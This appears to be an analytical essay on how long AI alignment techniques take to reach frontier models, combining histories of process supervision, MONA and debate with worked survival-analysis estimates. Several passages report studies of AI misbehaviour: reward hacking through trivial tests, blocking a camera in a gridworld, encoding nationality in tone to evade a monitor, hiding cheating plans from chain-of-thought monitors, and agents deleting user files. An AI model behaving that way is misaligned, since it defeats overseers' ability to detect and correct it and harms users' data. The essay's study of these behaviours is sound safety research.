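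This was a change for a company that had refused in January to use learned rewards for reasoning. It also avoided some of the original difficulties. Shao and colleagues didn't have to define a step, because the verifier gives one score to the whole argument. They accepted the need for retraining, which DeepSeek had complained about earlier. Their method is not process supervision in the sense used by Uesato and colleagues, though, since no individual step receives a reward.

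### MONA and the safety reason

In the same month as DeepSeek's report, Google DeepMind published a method that revived the safety argument. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, start from the fact that ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an action for everything that follows from it:

ordinary objective = reward now + expected later rewards.

That teaches an agent to plan ahead, but the plan may be to deceive whoever gives out the later rewards. MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, removes the later rewards and puts an overseer's judgement in their place:

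MONA objective = reward now + overseer's approval of this step.

The overseer looks ahead and approves actions that seem useful for the future. The agent can therefore learn long plans, but only those whose steps make sense to the overseer in advance.

In one experiment, a version of Gemini 1.5 Flash first wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code that had to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on their validity and correctness, but not on how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write trivial tests, which made it easy to write code that passed. With MONA, it got no reward for making the second step easier. The MONA-trained model received less reward in training, but its programs did better on separate, high-quality tests.

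Farquhar and colleagues also used a gridworld in which an agent pushes boxes into a hole. The episode ends once a camera detects a box going in. Each box adds 1 to the reward and each move subtracts 0.01, so blocking the camera to push in a second box increases the total reward if it takes fewer than 100 extra moves. An agent that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera, but one trained with MONA did not, because blocking the camera brought no immediate reward and the overseer's approval favoured pushing in a single box.

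In the language-model tests, both methods used the same step rewards. Step rewards alone didn't prevent the cheating, because ordinary reinforcement learning still passed later rewards back to earlier steps. In another test, cheating returned under MONA when the researchers calculated approval by having a fixed copy of the model finish the task and checking the result. Many PRMs get their automatic labels in a similar way, so those PRMs may help with credit assignment but cannot protect against this cheating.

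Farquhar and colleagues, who developed MONA, acknowledge two limits. It doesn't prevent cheating that takes a single step, such as writing code that stores the expected answers to the tests. It will also miss good strategies that no overseer would have approved in advance, which they compare to a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts at first took for a blunder. For these reasons they don't recommend MONA for current systems and present it as preparation for much more capable ones.

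### Keeping rewards away from the chain of thought

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer. In 2023, OpenAI said one benefit of process supervision was that it directly trains a model to produce a chain of thought that people endorse. Many safety researchers now see this as a risk. People can monitor a chain of thought for signs of cheating, but rewarding reasoning that looks acceptable may teach a model to hide those signs.

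Farquhar and colleagues observed such hiding in another experiment, in which a model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decide on the loan from the rewritten text alone. They built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model rarely triggered the monitor but still used nationality. It described the same finances more critically when the applicant was English than when she was Welsh, and then based its decision on the tone.

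The penalty apparently did not cause the hiding. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed it, rewarding mentions of nationality, and the model still encoded the information in the tone. Baker and co-workers at OpenAI provided more direct evidence in 2025 by penalising a reasoning model when a monitor found plans to cheat in its chain of thought. With enough of this training, the model kept cheating but stopped writing the plans down.

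Many researchers concluded that developers should not grade the chain of thought, so that it stays informative. Uesato and colleagues had already cautioned in 2022 that written reasoning doesn't necessarily represent what happens inside the network. Rewarding good steps improves the text but may not improve the computation behind it.

This norm discourages only some forms of process supervision. It discourages using PRMs to score a model's private reasoning during training, but not using a verifier to check a finished proof, which is the model's answer, or rewarding an agent's actions. One version of the technique may therefore remain unused because developers think it unsafe, while other versions spread.

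DeepSeek trained R1 with rewards that treated the chain of thought differently. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek explains that the helpfulness reward scored only the final summary, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. The safety reward scored the reasoning as well, and another reward encouraged the model to keep its chain of thought in one language. The last two rewards each scored the text as a whole rather than scoring each step.

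### Whether the gap counts as dormancy

| Date | Event | What received the score |
|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | Ought argues for supervising process | Nothing yet |
| November 2022 | Uesato and colleagues compare the two kinds of feedback | Single steps |
| May 2023 | OpenAI reports a negative alignment tax | Single steps, to rank finished solutions |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek reports its failure with PRMs | Final answers |
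| January 2025 | Farquhar and colleagues introduce MONA | Single steps, judged in advance |
| February 2025 | *VersaPRM* extends PRMs to many fields | Single steps |
| November 2025 | Shao and colleagues train a proof verifier | Whole proofs |
| May to October 2026 | *VeriGate*, *PRO-Step* and *BioPRM* appear | Single steps |

Under the example rule, process supervision was never dormant. It had an active enough start, with *AutoPRM*, the work on clinical notes, the ProcessBench test and at least two methods for producing step scores without human labels in 2024 alone, but no quiet years followed. It would not count as dormant even under a much looser rule, since new PRMs appeared in the month after DeepSeek's report. The ten-month interval was between two publications by one company.

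Process supervision also has no clear deployment. DeepSeek's report rules it out for R1, which had no step-level rewards for reasoning. The deployment date stays blank until someone checks the technical reports of other frontier models.

A dataset of alignment techniques should track the branch of process supervision that keeps the safety motivation, in which an overseer judges each step on its merits and not by its results. That branch runs from Ought's essay and the experiment by Uesato and colleagues to MONA, which *Thoughts on Process-Based Supervision* treats as a new name for the same idea. Process reward models (PRMs) trained on labels derived from outcomes mainly make training more efficient, so they belong in a separate record, as do verifiers of whole proofs. No deployment of the safety branch had been found by October 2026, 3.9 years after the starting date of November 2022.

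## Four ways to score a revived technique, and how far the estimate moves

Whether side-effect avoidance counts as deployed depends on the coding rule. In a small dataset, this one judgement can change the estimated typical adoption lag by years, as a worked example with ten techniques shows.

### Ten techniques in December 2026

The ten techniques below are an illustration, not a random sample of all the techniques ever proposed. Observation ends on 1 December 2026, and the example assumes that no developer deploys any of the undeployed techniques before then.

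| Technique | Proposed | First frontier deployment | Lag, or age if undeployed (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberative alignment | December 2024 | December 2024 | 0 |
| Constitutional AI | December 2022 | March 2023 | 0.25 |
| Instruction hierarchy | April 2024 | July 2024 | 0.25 |
| Human preferences | June 2017 | January 2022 | 4.6 |
| Process supervision | November 2022 | None | 4.0 |
| Recursive reward modelling | November 2018 | None | 8.0 |
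| Iterated amplification | October 2018 | None | 8.1 |
| Debate | May 2018 | None | 8.6 |
| Assistance games | June 2016 | None | 10.5 |
| Side-effect avoidance | June 2016 | Disputed | Depends on the scoring rule |

Deliberative alignment trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. In constitutional AI, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to a written list of principles. The instruction hierarchy trains a model to follow the higher-priority source when instructions conflict. In recursive reward modelling, AI assistants help people evaluate the outputs of the next model. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard question into parts, copies of a model answer the parts, and the next model learns to imitate the combined answer.

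Primary documents support the dates for human preferences, debate, side effects and the start of process supervision. The other dates are approximate, so the table is only illustrative until they are checked against the original papers and developers' announcements. Process supervision counts as undeployed in this example.

The closest thing to a published dataset is gentic.news' *The Deployment Atlas* (2026), which links AI techniques to the commercial products that use them and measures the time since each technique's origin paper. It lists nine alignment techniques, including constitutional AI and learning from human preferences, but not debate, side-effect avoidance or assistance games. Its lags also measure how long a particular product took to adopt a technique, rather than how long the first product took. For example, the slowest deployment it reports is Kimi K2.6, a model that used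 a mixture of experts (a design that activates only part of a network at a time) nine years after the origin paper. The fastest deployment it reports took 583 days, about six times the lag given above for constitutional AI. Its figures therefore can't fill in the ten rows.

### Calculating the survival curve by hand

The usual way to estimate a survival curve is the Kaplan–Meier method. The curve starts at 1, because every technique is undeployed at first, and falls only at ages when a deployment occurs. If n techniques are in the risk set at that age and developers deploy d of them, then

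share undeployed afterwards = share undeployed before × (n − d) / n.

*Using interpretable survival analysis to assess hospital length of stay* gives the size of the risk set at one event as the number at risk at the previous event, minus the events that occurred then and the records censored in between.

Under narrow coding, side-effect avoidance is still undeployed at 10.5 years, and the calculation has three steps.

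| Age (years) | Techniques at risk | Deployed at this age | Multiply by | Share undeployed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 | 0.900 |
| 0.25 | 9 | 2 | 7/9 | 0.700 |
| 4.6 | 6 | 1 | 5/6 | 0.583 |

Seven techniques remain after the deployments at 0.25 years, but only six are at risk at 4.6 years. Process supervision is four years old, so it provides no information about later ages. It still counts fully at the earlier steps because it was undeployed at those ages. The last deployment is at 4.6 years. The other five techniques leave the risk set as their observation ends, and the curve stays at 0.58 until it ends at 10.5 years.

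The median lag is the age at which the curve falls to 0.5. Clark and colleagues explain that researchers seldom use the mean for survival data because a few very long times distort it. Here the curve never falls to 0.5, so the median is "not reached", which means that the estimated median lies beyond 10.5 years, where the table has no data. It doesn't mean that half of all techniques will never be deployed.

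Counting only the deployed techniques gives a very different answer. Their lags are 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 4.6 years, with a median of three months. Adding the disputed record, side-effect avoidance at 9.4 years, leaves that median unchanged. This is the easiest estimate to calculate and the only one the disputed record doesn't affect, but it is stable only because it leaves out every technique still waiting to be deployed.

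The exact ages matter less than their order, and much less than whether each technique counts as deployed. If observation had ended in October 2026, the undeployed techniques would each be about two months younger, and every value of the curve would be the same. An error of a few months in the date of constitutional AI would make one step of the curve come earlier or later without changing where the curve ends.

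### Narrow and broad coding

Under broad coding, side-effect avoidance was deployed at 9.4 years, the time from June 2016 to OpenAI's release of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The first three steps stay the same and the calculation gains a fourth:

0.583 × 1/2 = 0.292.

The median, previously not reached, is now 9.4 years, because a single entry brings the curve below one half at that point.

Narrow coding measures how long a particular mechanism takes to reach a frontier model, which a funder needs to know before paying for more work on impact penalties. The best argument for it is that it doesn't credit research with something it may not have caused. If OpenAI's training counts as adoption of the 2016 research, the research appears to have been useful even if nobody at OpenAI used any of it.

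Requiring an exact match would leave few deployments to count, because methods nearly always change before they reach a product, as learning from human preferences did.

Broad coding measures the time from when researchers describe a safety problem to when a developer trains a released model to avoid it. This is closer to what the public cares about, because a user whose files survive doesn't mind whether the model calculated an attainable-utility penalty. The 2016 proposal also named a problem and suggested several solutions, so singling out the penalty as the true mechanism is a judgement made later.

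But a method can easily satisfy part of a broad aim. OpenAI's training covers one of many side effects. An analyst who counts that as deployment needs to say how much of the aim a method must cover. Otherwise, almost any safety training will count as deployment of some old proposal.

The 9.4-year figure is also an upper limit under this rule, because OpenAI described its test for destructive actions as new in November 2025 but did not rule out similar training in earlier models.

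### Why one late deployment halves the curve

Each deployment multiplies the curve by (n − 1)/n, where n is the number of techniques still at risk. The first deployment, with ten techniques at risk, lowers the curve by a tenth. By 9.4 years only side-effect avoidance and assistance games are left, so one deployment cuts the curve in half.

Another way to do the same calculation shows where this weight comes from. Each of the ten techniques starts with a weight of 0.1. When observation of a technique ends before it is deployed, its weight passes in equal shares to the techniques still at risk. Each deployment lowers the curve by the deployed technique's weight.

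| Observation ends for | Age (years) | Techniques left at risk | Weight of each afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process supervision | 4.0 | 6 | 0.117 |
| Recursive reward modelling | 8.0 | 4 | 0.146 |
| Iterated amplification | 8.1 | 3 | 0.194 |
| Debate | 8.6 | 2 | 0.292 |

By 9.4 years, side-effect avoidance has a weight of 0.292, nearly three times its original weight, because it has received part of the weight of four techniques that nobody has deployed. The method in effect assumes that debate, iterated amplification and the others will behave like the two oldest techniques in the table. If one of those two is deployed, the estimate counts about half of the others as deployed by the same age.

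The estimate therefore depends heavily on when the deployment happens and on which techniques are included. If OpenAI had released the model when side-effect avoidance was 7.9 years old, five techniques would have been at risk, and the curve would have fallen only to 0.47. Adding three more undeployed proposals from June 2016 would leave the curve at 0.55 after the deployment at 9.4 years, so the median would again not be reached.

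Zabor, Pennell and Patil (2026), in *Practical guidance for collecting reproducible time-to-event endpoints in retrospective observational oncology studies*, suggest as a rule of thumb ending a survival curve where fewer than about five patients remain at risk. In their example, a lung cancer dataset with 228 patients, only three were still at risk at 30 months, so they recommend stopping at 24. The same rule would end the curve for the ten techniques in the table at 8.0 years. Narrow and broad coding produce the same curve up to that age and differ only in the part the rule would remove.

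The estimated share of techniques deployed within six years is 42% under either rule, so the choice between the rules doesn't affect a planner who expects very capable AI systems in six years. It matters only at a ten-year horizon, where the estimate is 42% under narrow coding and 71% under broad coding.

### Restarting the clock

The remaining two rules treat the years from 2016 and the later work on language-model agents as two separate attempts at side-effect avoidance, because very little happened to the technique for part of its history.

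One option is to measure the lag from the technique's revival and leave out the earlier period. Ruan and colleagues published ToolEmu, their simulated test of risky actions by agents, in September 2023, and OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max later, giving a lag of about 2.1 years.

The other option records the two periods of work separately. The first, from 2016 to 2021, counts as an undeployed technique censored at five years. The second counts as a deployment after 2.1 years. The dataset then has eleven records for ten techniques.

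| Age (years) | Restarted clock: at risk | Restarted clock: share undeployed | Separate spells: at risk | Separate spells: share undeployed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.900 | 11 | 0.909 |
| 0.25 | 9 | 0.700 | 10 | 0.727 |
| 2.1 | 7 | 0.600 | 8 | 0.636 |
| 4.6 | 5 | 0.480 | 6 | 0.530 |

With a restarted clock, the median lag is 4.6 years. With separate spells, the share still undeployed falls only to 0.53, so the median is not reached. The final shares under the two rules differ by only 0.05, but they are on opposite sides of one half, so the median exaggerates the difference. The share undeployed at a fixed age is a steadier way to compare the rules.

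A planner can use a restarted clock to estimate how quickly a safety problem can be addressed once systems with that problem exist. The best argument for it is that the later work was a new start, since agents had gone from moving around grids in 2018 to being able to delete files in 2023. Experience from 2016 to 2021 may therefore be a poor guide to how long such work takes now.

The objection to restarting the clock is that it discards 7.3 years in which the technique was under observation and nobody deployed it. An analyst would probably never think to restart the clock for assistance games, because nothing has happened to suggest a new starting date. If only successful techniques get a restart, the estimated lag is bound to fall. Zabor and colleagues advise researchers to define the starting date the same way for every subject, so a later start for language-model techniques would have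 to apply to debate as well.

The median of 4.6 years also depends on one row, deliberative alignment. Zabor and colleagues require every subject to be free of the event at time zero, and deliberative alignment does not meet this requirement because OpenAI was already using it in released models when it published the method. Without that row, the restarted curve ends at 0.53 instead of 0.48, so it does not reach its median either. Under broad coding, the median stays at 9.4 years without the row, though the curve ends slightly higher, at 0.32.

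Keeping separate spells measures how likely a period of active work on a technique is to lead to deployment, and how soon. Its main advantage over a simple restart is that it keeps the unsuccessful first attempt in the data. It also avoids counting years in which nobody was trying.

However, it violates the assumption that censoring is uninformative, since the first spell ended because researchers lost interest. This doesn't affect the results in this table, because no deployment in either spell calculation comes after five years. In a larger dataset, it would make deployment look more likely than it was.

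Unlike narrow and broad coding, both rules also need evidence that the technique went dormant, and for side-effect avoidance that evidence is incomplete. Zabor and colleagues offer no guidance here, because they leave out recurring events and data in which subjects move between several states.

### How wide the intervals are

With so few techniques, chance alone could produce large differences. The standard error of a Kaplan–Meier estimate usually comes from Greenwood's formula. If S is the share undeployed, then

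σ² = sum, over all deployment ages so far, of d / [n × (n − d)]

standard error = S × σ.

Under narrow coding the sum is 1/90 + 2/63 + 1/30 = 0.076, so σ is 0.276 and the standard error is 0.161. A simple 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of 0.583, from 0.27 to 0.90.

Under broad coding, the deployment at 9.4 years adds 1/(2 × 1) = 0.5 to the sum, over six times as much as all the earlier deployments together. The standard error rises to 0.221 and the interval runs from −0.14 to 0.73, although a share of techniques cannot be negative. Shah (2026) warns that simple intervals can fall outside the possible range and can mislead when there are few events.

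One remedy, given by Breheny, in *Survival Data Analysis*, is to calculate the interval on a transformed scale and convert it back. The two limits are

S raised to the power exp(+1.96σ / |log S|) and S raised to the power exp(−1.96σ / |log S|).

For broad coding, σ is 0.759 and log S is −1.232, so the two powers are 3.35 and 0.30. The limits are 0.02 and 0.69, both within the possible range of 0 to 1. The same calculation gives the following results for each rule.

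| Scoring rule | Record for side-effect avoidance | Share undeployed at 5 years | Share at end of curve | 95% interval at end | Median (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow coding | Undeployed at 10.5 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.23 to 0.82 | Not reached |
| Broad coding | Deployed at 9.4 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.02 to 0.69 | 9.4 |
| Restarted clock | Deployed at 2.1 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.16 to 0.74 | 4.6 |
| Separate spells | Deployed at 2.1, and undeployed at 5.0 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.21 to 0.77 | Not reached |

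The median of 9.4 years is nearly uninformative. At three months, the interval around the curve already runs from 0.33 to 0.89, so the data are compatible with a median that short. The interval's upper limit never falls to one half, so the data place no maximum on the median.

The true uncertainty is probably even greater. Greenwood's formula understates the variance in small samples, according to *Methods for Improving the Variance Estimator of the Kaplan–Meier Survival Function*. Fay, Brittain and Proschan (2013) add in *Pointwise confidence intervals for a survival distribution with small samples* that the usual intervals can miss the true value too often when there are few events or near the end of the curve. The broad-coding estimate has both problems. For separate spells, Greenwood's formula also treats the two spells of one technique as unrelated. All four intervals assume a random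 sample of techniques, but this list was hand-picked.

The choice of scoring rule matters even though the four intervals overlap almost completely, because more data would narrow the intervals without reducing the disagreement between the rules. In a table of 1,000 techniques with the same proportion of disputed records, the intervals would be about a tenth as wide, but narrow coding would still give 0.58 and broad coding 0.29.

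### Applying one rule to every row

The comparison so far changes only one record, but an analyst who adopts a rule has to apply it to the whole table, which can change the result again.

Narrow coding passes this test easily. It raises the lag for human preferences from 4.6 to 5.5 years, and the curve falls a little later but still ends at 0.58.

Broad coding gives a worse estimate. Under the generous version that treats learning from preferences as a restricted assistance game, assistance games count as deployed in January 2022, at 5.6 years. Five techniques were at risk at that age, so the curve drops from 0.58 to 0.47 and the median falls from 9.4 years to 5.6. Only side-effect avoidance is left at 9.4 years, so its deployment takes the curve to zero. This would imply that every technique is deployed within 9.4 years, although four of the ten in the table have not been.

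Process supervision matters too. Suppose that a search of technical reports showed that a developer had used it in a frontier model before it was four years old. Even with side-effect avoidance left undeployed, the curve would fall to exactly 0.5 at 4.6 years:

9/10 × 7/9 × 6/7 × 5/6 = 0.5.

The median would then be 4.6 years under narrow coding, so a missed deployment in the record of process supervision would move the headline figure as much as the argument about side effects.

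Zabor and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with patients whose cause of death is unknown. They recommend repeating the analysis as if all of them had died of the disease, then as if none had, and then with assumptions in between. For the ten techniques, reporting a range is likewise more useful than defending one estimate. The three disputed records are process supervision, assistance games and side-effect avoidance. If none counts as deployed, the median is not reached. If all three count, with process supervision deployed before age four, the median is 4.6 years.

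### When a technique splits into branches

A revived technique is often more accurately described as having split. For example, researchers still work on the original impact penalty, while OpenAI's training is a different method with a related aim. Restarting the clock and keeping separate spells both assume instead that one technique stopped and started again.

The original technique's record still runs from its original starting date until a developer deploys that technique or observation ends. A branch that changes how the method works gets its own record, starting when somebody first proposed the branch in public. Both records carry the same family label, so an analyst can also count the family once, from its earliest proposal to the first deployment of any branch.

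For side effects, this gives a penalty still undeployed at 10.5 years and a training method deployed at 2.1 years. The curve ends at 0.53, as it does with separate spells, but this avoids the weakness of that rule, which required the analyst to pretend that observation of the penalty ended in 2021.

Deciding when a branch began is harder. Dating OpenAI's method from ToolEmu is generous, because ToolEmu tested agents and did not train them. OpenAI apparently first described the training in the document it published with the model, which would make the lag zero. Choosing between 0 and 2.1 years doesn't change where this curve ends. In general, though, the more finely an analyst divides a technique into branches, the closer each branch's proposal is to its deployment, and the shorter the lags look.

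In the Deployment Atlas, gentic.news lists learning from human preferences (origin June 2017) and reinforcement learning from human feedback (origin March 2022) as separate techniques. OpenAI had made InstructGPT the default in its API in January 2022, before the second technique's supposed origin. Adding the second technique to the ten as an eleventh, with a lag of zero, would lower the end of the narrow-coding curve from 0.58 to 0.53, although no developer had deployed anything new. A family label prevents this double counting.

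The table's record for process supervision covers the branch that keeps the safety motivation, and the other branches would share its family label. The analyst should divide a family into branches before checking which ones developers have deployed. Otherwise, the analyst may be tempted to draw the boundary where the successful part begins.

### What a dataset should record

No single rule suits every user, so a dataset should store the facts each user needs to apply their own. Zabor and colleagues recommend the same for medical records. Researchers should collect every plausible starting date, not only the one from the main analysis, and keep the components of an event separate instead of reducing them to a single yes or no.

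Five fields are enough to score an alignment technique under all four rules. Here they are filled in for one technique with a disputed history and one that never went dormant.

| Field | Side-effect avoidance | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| First proposal | June 2016 | May 2018 |
| Last activity before a gap | About 2021 for the penalties | No gap |
| Revival | September 2023 for tests of language-model agents; May 2026 for the penalty | None |
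| Highest level reached, with date | By aim: frontier deployment, November 2025. By mechanism: new research, May 2026 | Arguably near-frontier training, August 2026 |
| Basis for judging it the same technique | Similar aim, different mechanism, no known citation of the earlier work | Models compete for a judge's verdict, as in the proposal |

The first and fourth fields are enough for narrow and broad coding. With the dates of last activity and revival, a user can restart the clock or separate the spells. The last field matters most because careful people are most likely to disagree about it. It should quote the developer's description of the method and list what changed since the proposal, so that a reader can overrule the verdict without repeating the research.

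That field should also record how certain the judgement is. Zabor and colleagues suggest labelling a cause of death as confirmed, presumed or unknown, and recording where the information came from. On the same scale, a deployment would be confirmed if the developer said it used a named method, and presumed if it closely resembled the method but the developer hadn't said so. Presumed is the most anyone can claim for side-effect avoidance.

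Every record also needs the date when someone last checked for a deployment. Analysts can easily confuse this with the date of last activity. Zabor and colleagues describe the same mistake in cancer research, where analysts treat the date a patient was last known to be alive as the date the patient was last known to be free of a recurrence. A paper from 2021 shows that someone was working on penalties that year, but it doesn't rule out that a developer was using them. Only a search of developers' documents can establish how long a technique has gone without a documented deployment.

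Deployment dates can also be uncertain. A developer may release a model in spring but not explain how it trained the model until autumn, or may give only the year. The record should then contain the earliest and latest possible dates and a note on the source's precision. For human preferences, these would be January and November 2022, and a user could calculate the curve with each.

Finally, the dataset needs a dated log of corrections. Zabor and colleagues point out that an update changes the data behind every analysis, so researchers have to rerun them all, including the checks with alternative definitions. An old deployment discovered late changes the risk set at every later age, and therefore the weight of every technique not yet deployed.

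## When the clock should start: years in which deployment was impossible

The lags calculated so far mostly run from the first proposal, so they include years in which no developer could have deployed the technique. Before anyone can use a technique in a frontier model, certain preconditions have to be met, such as the existence of a suitable product or a model with the right skills. Measuring the lag from the point when these preconditions are met makes the typical lag in the illustrative ten-row table much shorter.

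### What had to exist first

A technique proposed in 2016 could not be deployed in a frontier language model until a developer offered one to users. On 11 June 2020, OpenAI (2020) announced its API, which gave selected customers access to models from the GPT-3 family. In September, OpenAI (2020) called the API its first commercial product. By then, side-effect avoidance and assistance games were four years old, and learning from human preferences was three. The June announcement listed human feedback as one way customers could tune a model, so learning from preferences was apparently close to ready when the API launched.

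Other starting dates are defensible. The clock could start in 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2, an earlier language model, for anyone to download, because frontier deployment requires a release but not a sale. It could also start on 18 November 2021, when OpenAI (2021) removed the API waitlist in supported countries, since most developers could not use the API freely until then.

OpenAI's training against side effects also had to wait until models could edit a user's files, because before then there was little use in teaching them not to undo the user's edits. The clock should arguably start in April 2025, when OpenAI launched Codex CLI, a coding agent that runs in the user's own terminal. *Introducing Codex* (2025) announced a second agent on 16 May 2025, six months before the release of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Users' unfinished edits were in less danger from this one, because it worked on a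 copy of the project in an isolated cloud container and users could not redirect it during a task.

The agent's standing instructions in May also told it not to modify existing commits (saved versions of a project). An analyst using broad coding criteria could count that instruction as the first deployment, which would leave no lag after the launch.

Debate needs models that can argue and judges who can follow the argument. Its proposers acknowledged that no such models existed. Irving and colleagues wrote in 2018 that dialogue models "remain far from human performance". *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) described debates in ordinary language as "well beyond the capabilities of present AI systems" and proposed experiments in which people played every role.

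That paper also suggested, as an intuition, that debate may only work with judges above some threshold of ability, and that it would make a weaker judge's errors worse instead of correcting them. It left open which side of the threshold people are on.

Majority voting, similarly, improves accuracy only if judges are right more than half the time. If five independent judges are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right 68% of the time, but if each is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 32% of the time. Carro and colleagues, who found that debate helped human judges more than it helped weaker models, propose using several judges, which researchers have recommended but seldom tested. This would help less if the judges shared the same blind spots. Model judges may therefore still not meet the precondition in October 2026.

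### Why work picked up

Preconditions make deployment possible but don't explain why anyone does the work. The table compares five possible causes of the recent activity. A cause is "stated" if the people who did the new work gave it as a reason, and "inferred" if only dates and circumstances point to it.

| Possible cause | Debate | Side effects | Process supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models able to argue or judge | Inferred | Inferred | Inferred |
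| Cheap reinforcement learning for outside researchers | Inferred | None found | None found |
| Products that expose the problem | None found | Stated by OpenAI | None found |
| Failures of the rival method | Stated by Kenton and colleagues | None found | Stated by Shao and colleagues |
| Funding | Inferred, weakly | None found | None found |

The best-documented cause of debate's return is the failure of its rival, training on an AI judge's verdicts. Kenton and colleagues expected that this method could become dominant for tasks without known answers, and they wanted to stop models from exploiting the judge. They also tried two remedies simpler than debate, but both did worse than the ordinary method. The model learned to exploit the judge even sooner when the judge compared two solutions, and its accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly when it had to set out its solution in numbered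 steps.

Better models plausibly made this work possible, since the proposers had named the lack of them as an obstacle. Kenton and colleagues come close to saying so when they contrast their capable models and harder problems with those in earlier studies. But they give reward hacking as their motive, not the arrival of better models.

The evidence on cost is weaker. On a commercial training service in 2026, a 100-step debate run with an open model of 30 billion parameters cost about $250. Running four versions of an experiment three times each would cost about $3,000, which a small team might afford. These prices cannot explain the largest run, because Google DeepMind did not depend on them. In that run, debate also took more training steps than its rival to peak, partly because the researchers had to cut the learning rate by three quarters to keep two-player training stable.

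The evidence for funding comes from an acknowledgement in which Elasky and colleagues thank Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, for support and the AI company Thinking Machines for API credits. They also built on software that Samuel Arnesen had written for debate experiments, which probably saved them work. The acknowledgement doesn't show whether the research would have happened without the funding and credits.

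OpenAI said it addressed side effects because it had seen this failure in its own Codex models, and it repeated this explanation a month later for GPT-5.2-Codex. Wider evidence came in April 2026, when *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analysed 207 incidents and exploits in which agents harmed files or leaked their contents. Overwriting and other harmful writes made up 44%, deletions 39% and leaked secrets 17%. In one incident, an agent corrupted a settings file during an installation and then deleted it, so the user lost all the server settings and access tokens.

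In 42% of the reports, the harm reached beyond the project the agent was working on. OpenAI's training covered edits within a project, so it addresses only part of the problem. These percentages come from a collection of failures, so they don't measure how often agents cause harm in normal use.

An analyst should start the clock later only if deployment was impossible at first, as it can be without capable models or suitable products. Years when developers were short of money or satisfied with a rival method belong in the lag. Developers could have deployed the technique anyway, and these delays are part of what a planner wants to predict.

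### How later starting dates change the median

Under broad coding and the original clock, the median lag in the illustrative table is 9.4 years. If instead no clock starts before June 2020, the four techniques proposed after that date keep their original start dates, and the other six all start in that month.

| Age (years) | Techniques at risk | Deployed at this age | Share undeployed |
|---|---|---|---|
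| 0 | 10 | Deliberative alignment | 0.900 |
| 0.25 | 9 | Constitutional AI and the instruction hierarchy | 0.700 |
| 1.6 | 7 | Human preferences | 0.600 |
| 5.4 | 5 | Side-effect avoidance | 0.480 |

The median falls to 5.4 years. If the clock for side-effect avoidance starts at the launch of the Codex agent in May 2025, its lag is only 0.5 years, and its deployment comes before that of human preferences:

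0.700 × 6/7 × 5/6 = 0.500.

The median lag is now 1.6 years, where the curve reaches one half. Counting from Codex CLI's launch in April 2025 would make the lag for side effects about 0.6 years and leave the median unchanged.

| Earliest starting date | Lag for human preferences | Lag for side effects | Median lag | Share undeployed at 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First proposal | 4.6 | 9.4 | 9.4 | 0.58 |
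| June 2020 | 1.6 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 0.60 |
| November 2021 | 0.2 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0.50 |
| June 2020, but May 2025 for side effects | 1.6 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.50 |
| November 2021, but May 2025 for side effects | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

The choice of starting date can therefore move the median from 9.4 years to six months, although no technique reached users sooner. The share still undeployed at five years moves much less, from 0.50 to 0.60. It is slightly higher in the June 2020 row than under the original clock because human preferences are deployed at 1.6 years instead of 4.6. Process supervision is still in the risk set at 1.6 years but has left it by 4.6, so the earlier deployment lowers the curve less.

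The median of 1.6 years is especially fragile because the curve only just reaches 0.5. With one more undeployed technique from before 2020, the curve would fall only to 0.55 and there would be no median. Narrow coding with a June 2020 start also gives no median, because the curve never falls below 0.60.

### Delayed entry

The standard statistical alternative is delayed entry, also called left truncation. It keeps the original clock but adds each subject to the risk set only from the age at which researchers could have observed the event. Suppose a study of lifespans recruits people when they move into a retirement home. A woman who arrives at 75 counts toward estimates of the risk of death only from 75 onward, because the study would never have included her if she had died earlier.

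For the ten techniques, age still runs from the first proposal, but none joins the risk set before June 2020. Human preferences joins at age 3.0, side-effect avoidance and assistance games at 4.0, debate at 2.1, and iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling at about 1.6. Only the other four techniques, deliberative alignment, constitutional AI, the instruction hierarchy and process supervision, are at risk at age zero.

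| Age (years) | Techniques at risk | Number deployed | Share undeployed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1 | 0.750 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 2 | 0.250 |
| 4.6 | 6 | 1 | 0.208 |
| 9.4 | 2 | 1 | 0.104 |

The median is 0.25 years, or three months. The risk set doubles between the second and third rows as the older techniques join, but by then the curve has fallen to a quarter and cannot rise. Delaying the entry of side-effect avoidance until the Codex launch, at age 8.9, would not change the median.

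This calculation assumes that the older techniques would have been deployed as quickly as the four recent ones if the products had existed from the start. That is doubtful, because OpenAI was already using deliberative alignment in released models when it published the technique. Nobody has shown that debate would have been ready within three months of its proposal.

The result is also extremely sensitive to the list of techniques. Without process supervision, both techniques still at risk at three months are deployed at that age, so the curve drops to zero. It would then imply that every technique reaches a frontier model within three months, although four others in the table have waited at least eight years. The opposite happens if three undeployed proposals from 2023 to 2025 join the list, as doubly-efficient debate, prover-estimator debate and MONA could. At three months the curve would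 stand at

6/7 × 4/6 = 0.571,

and it would not fall below one half until human preferences were deployed. The median would jump from three months to 4.6 years.

The 95% interval reflects some of this instability. For the share of techniques undeployed at three months, it runs from 0.01 to 0.67, using the same transformed-scale method as before. The data are therefore compatible both with almost immediate deployment and with most techniques still being undeployed at that point.

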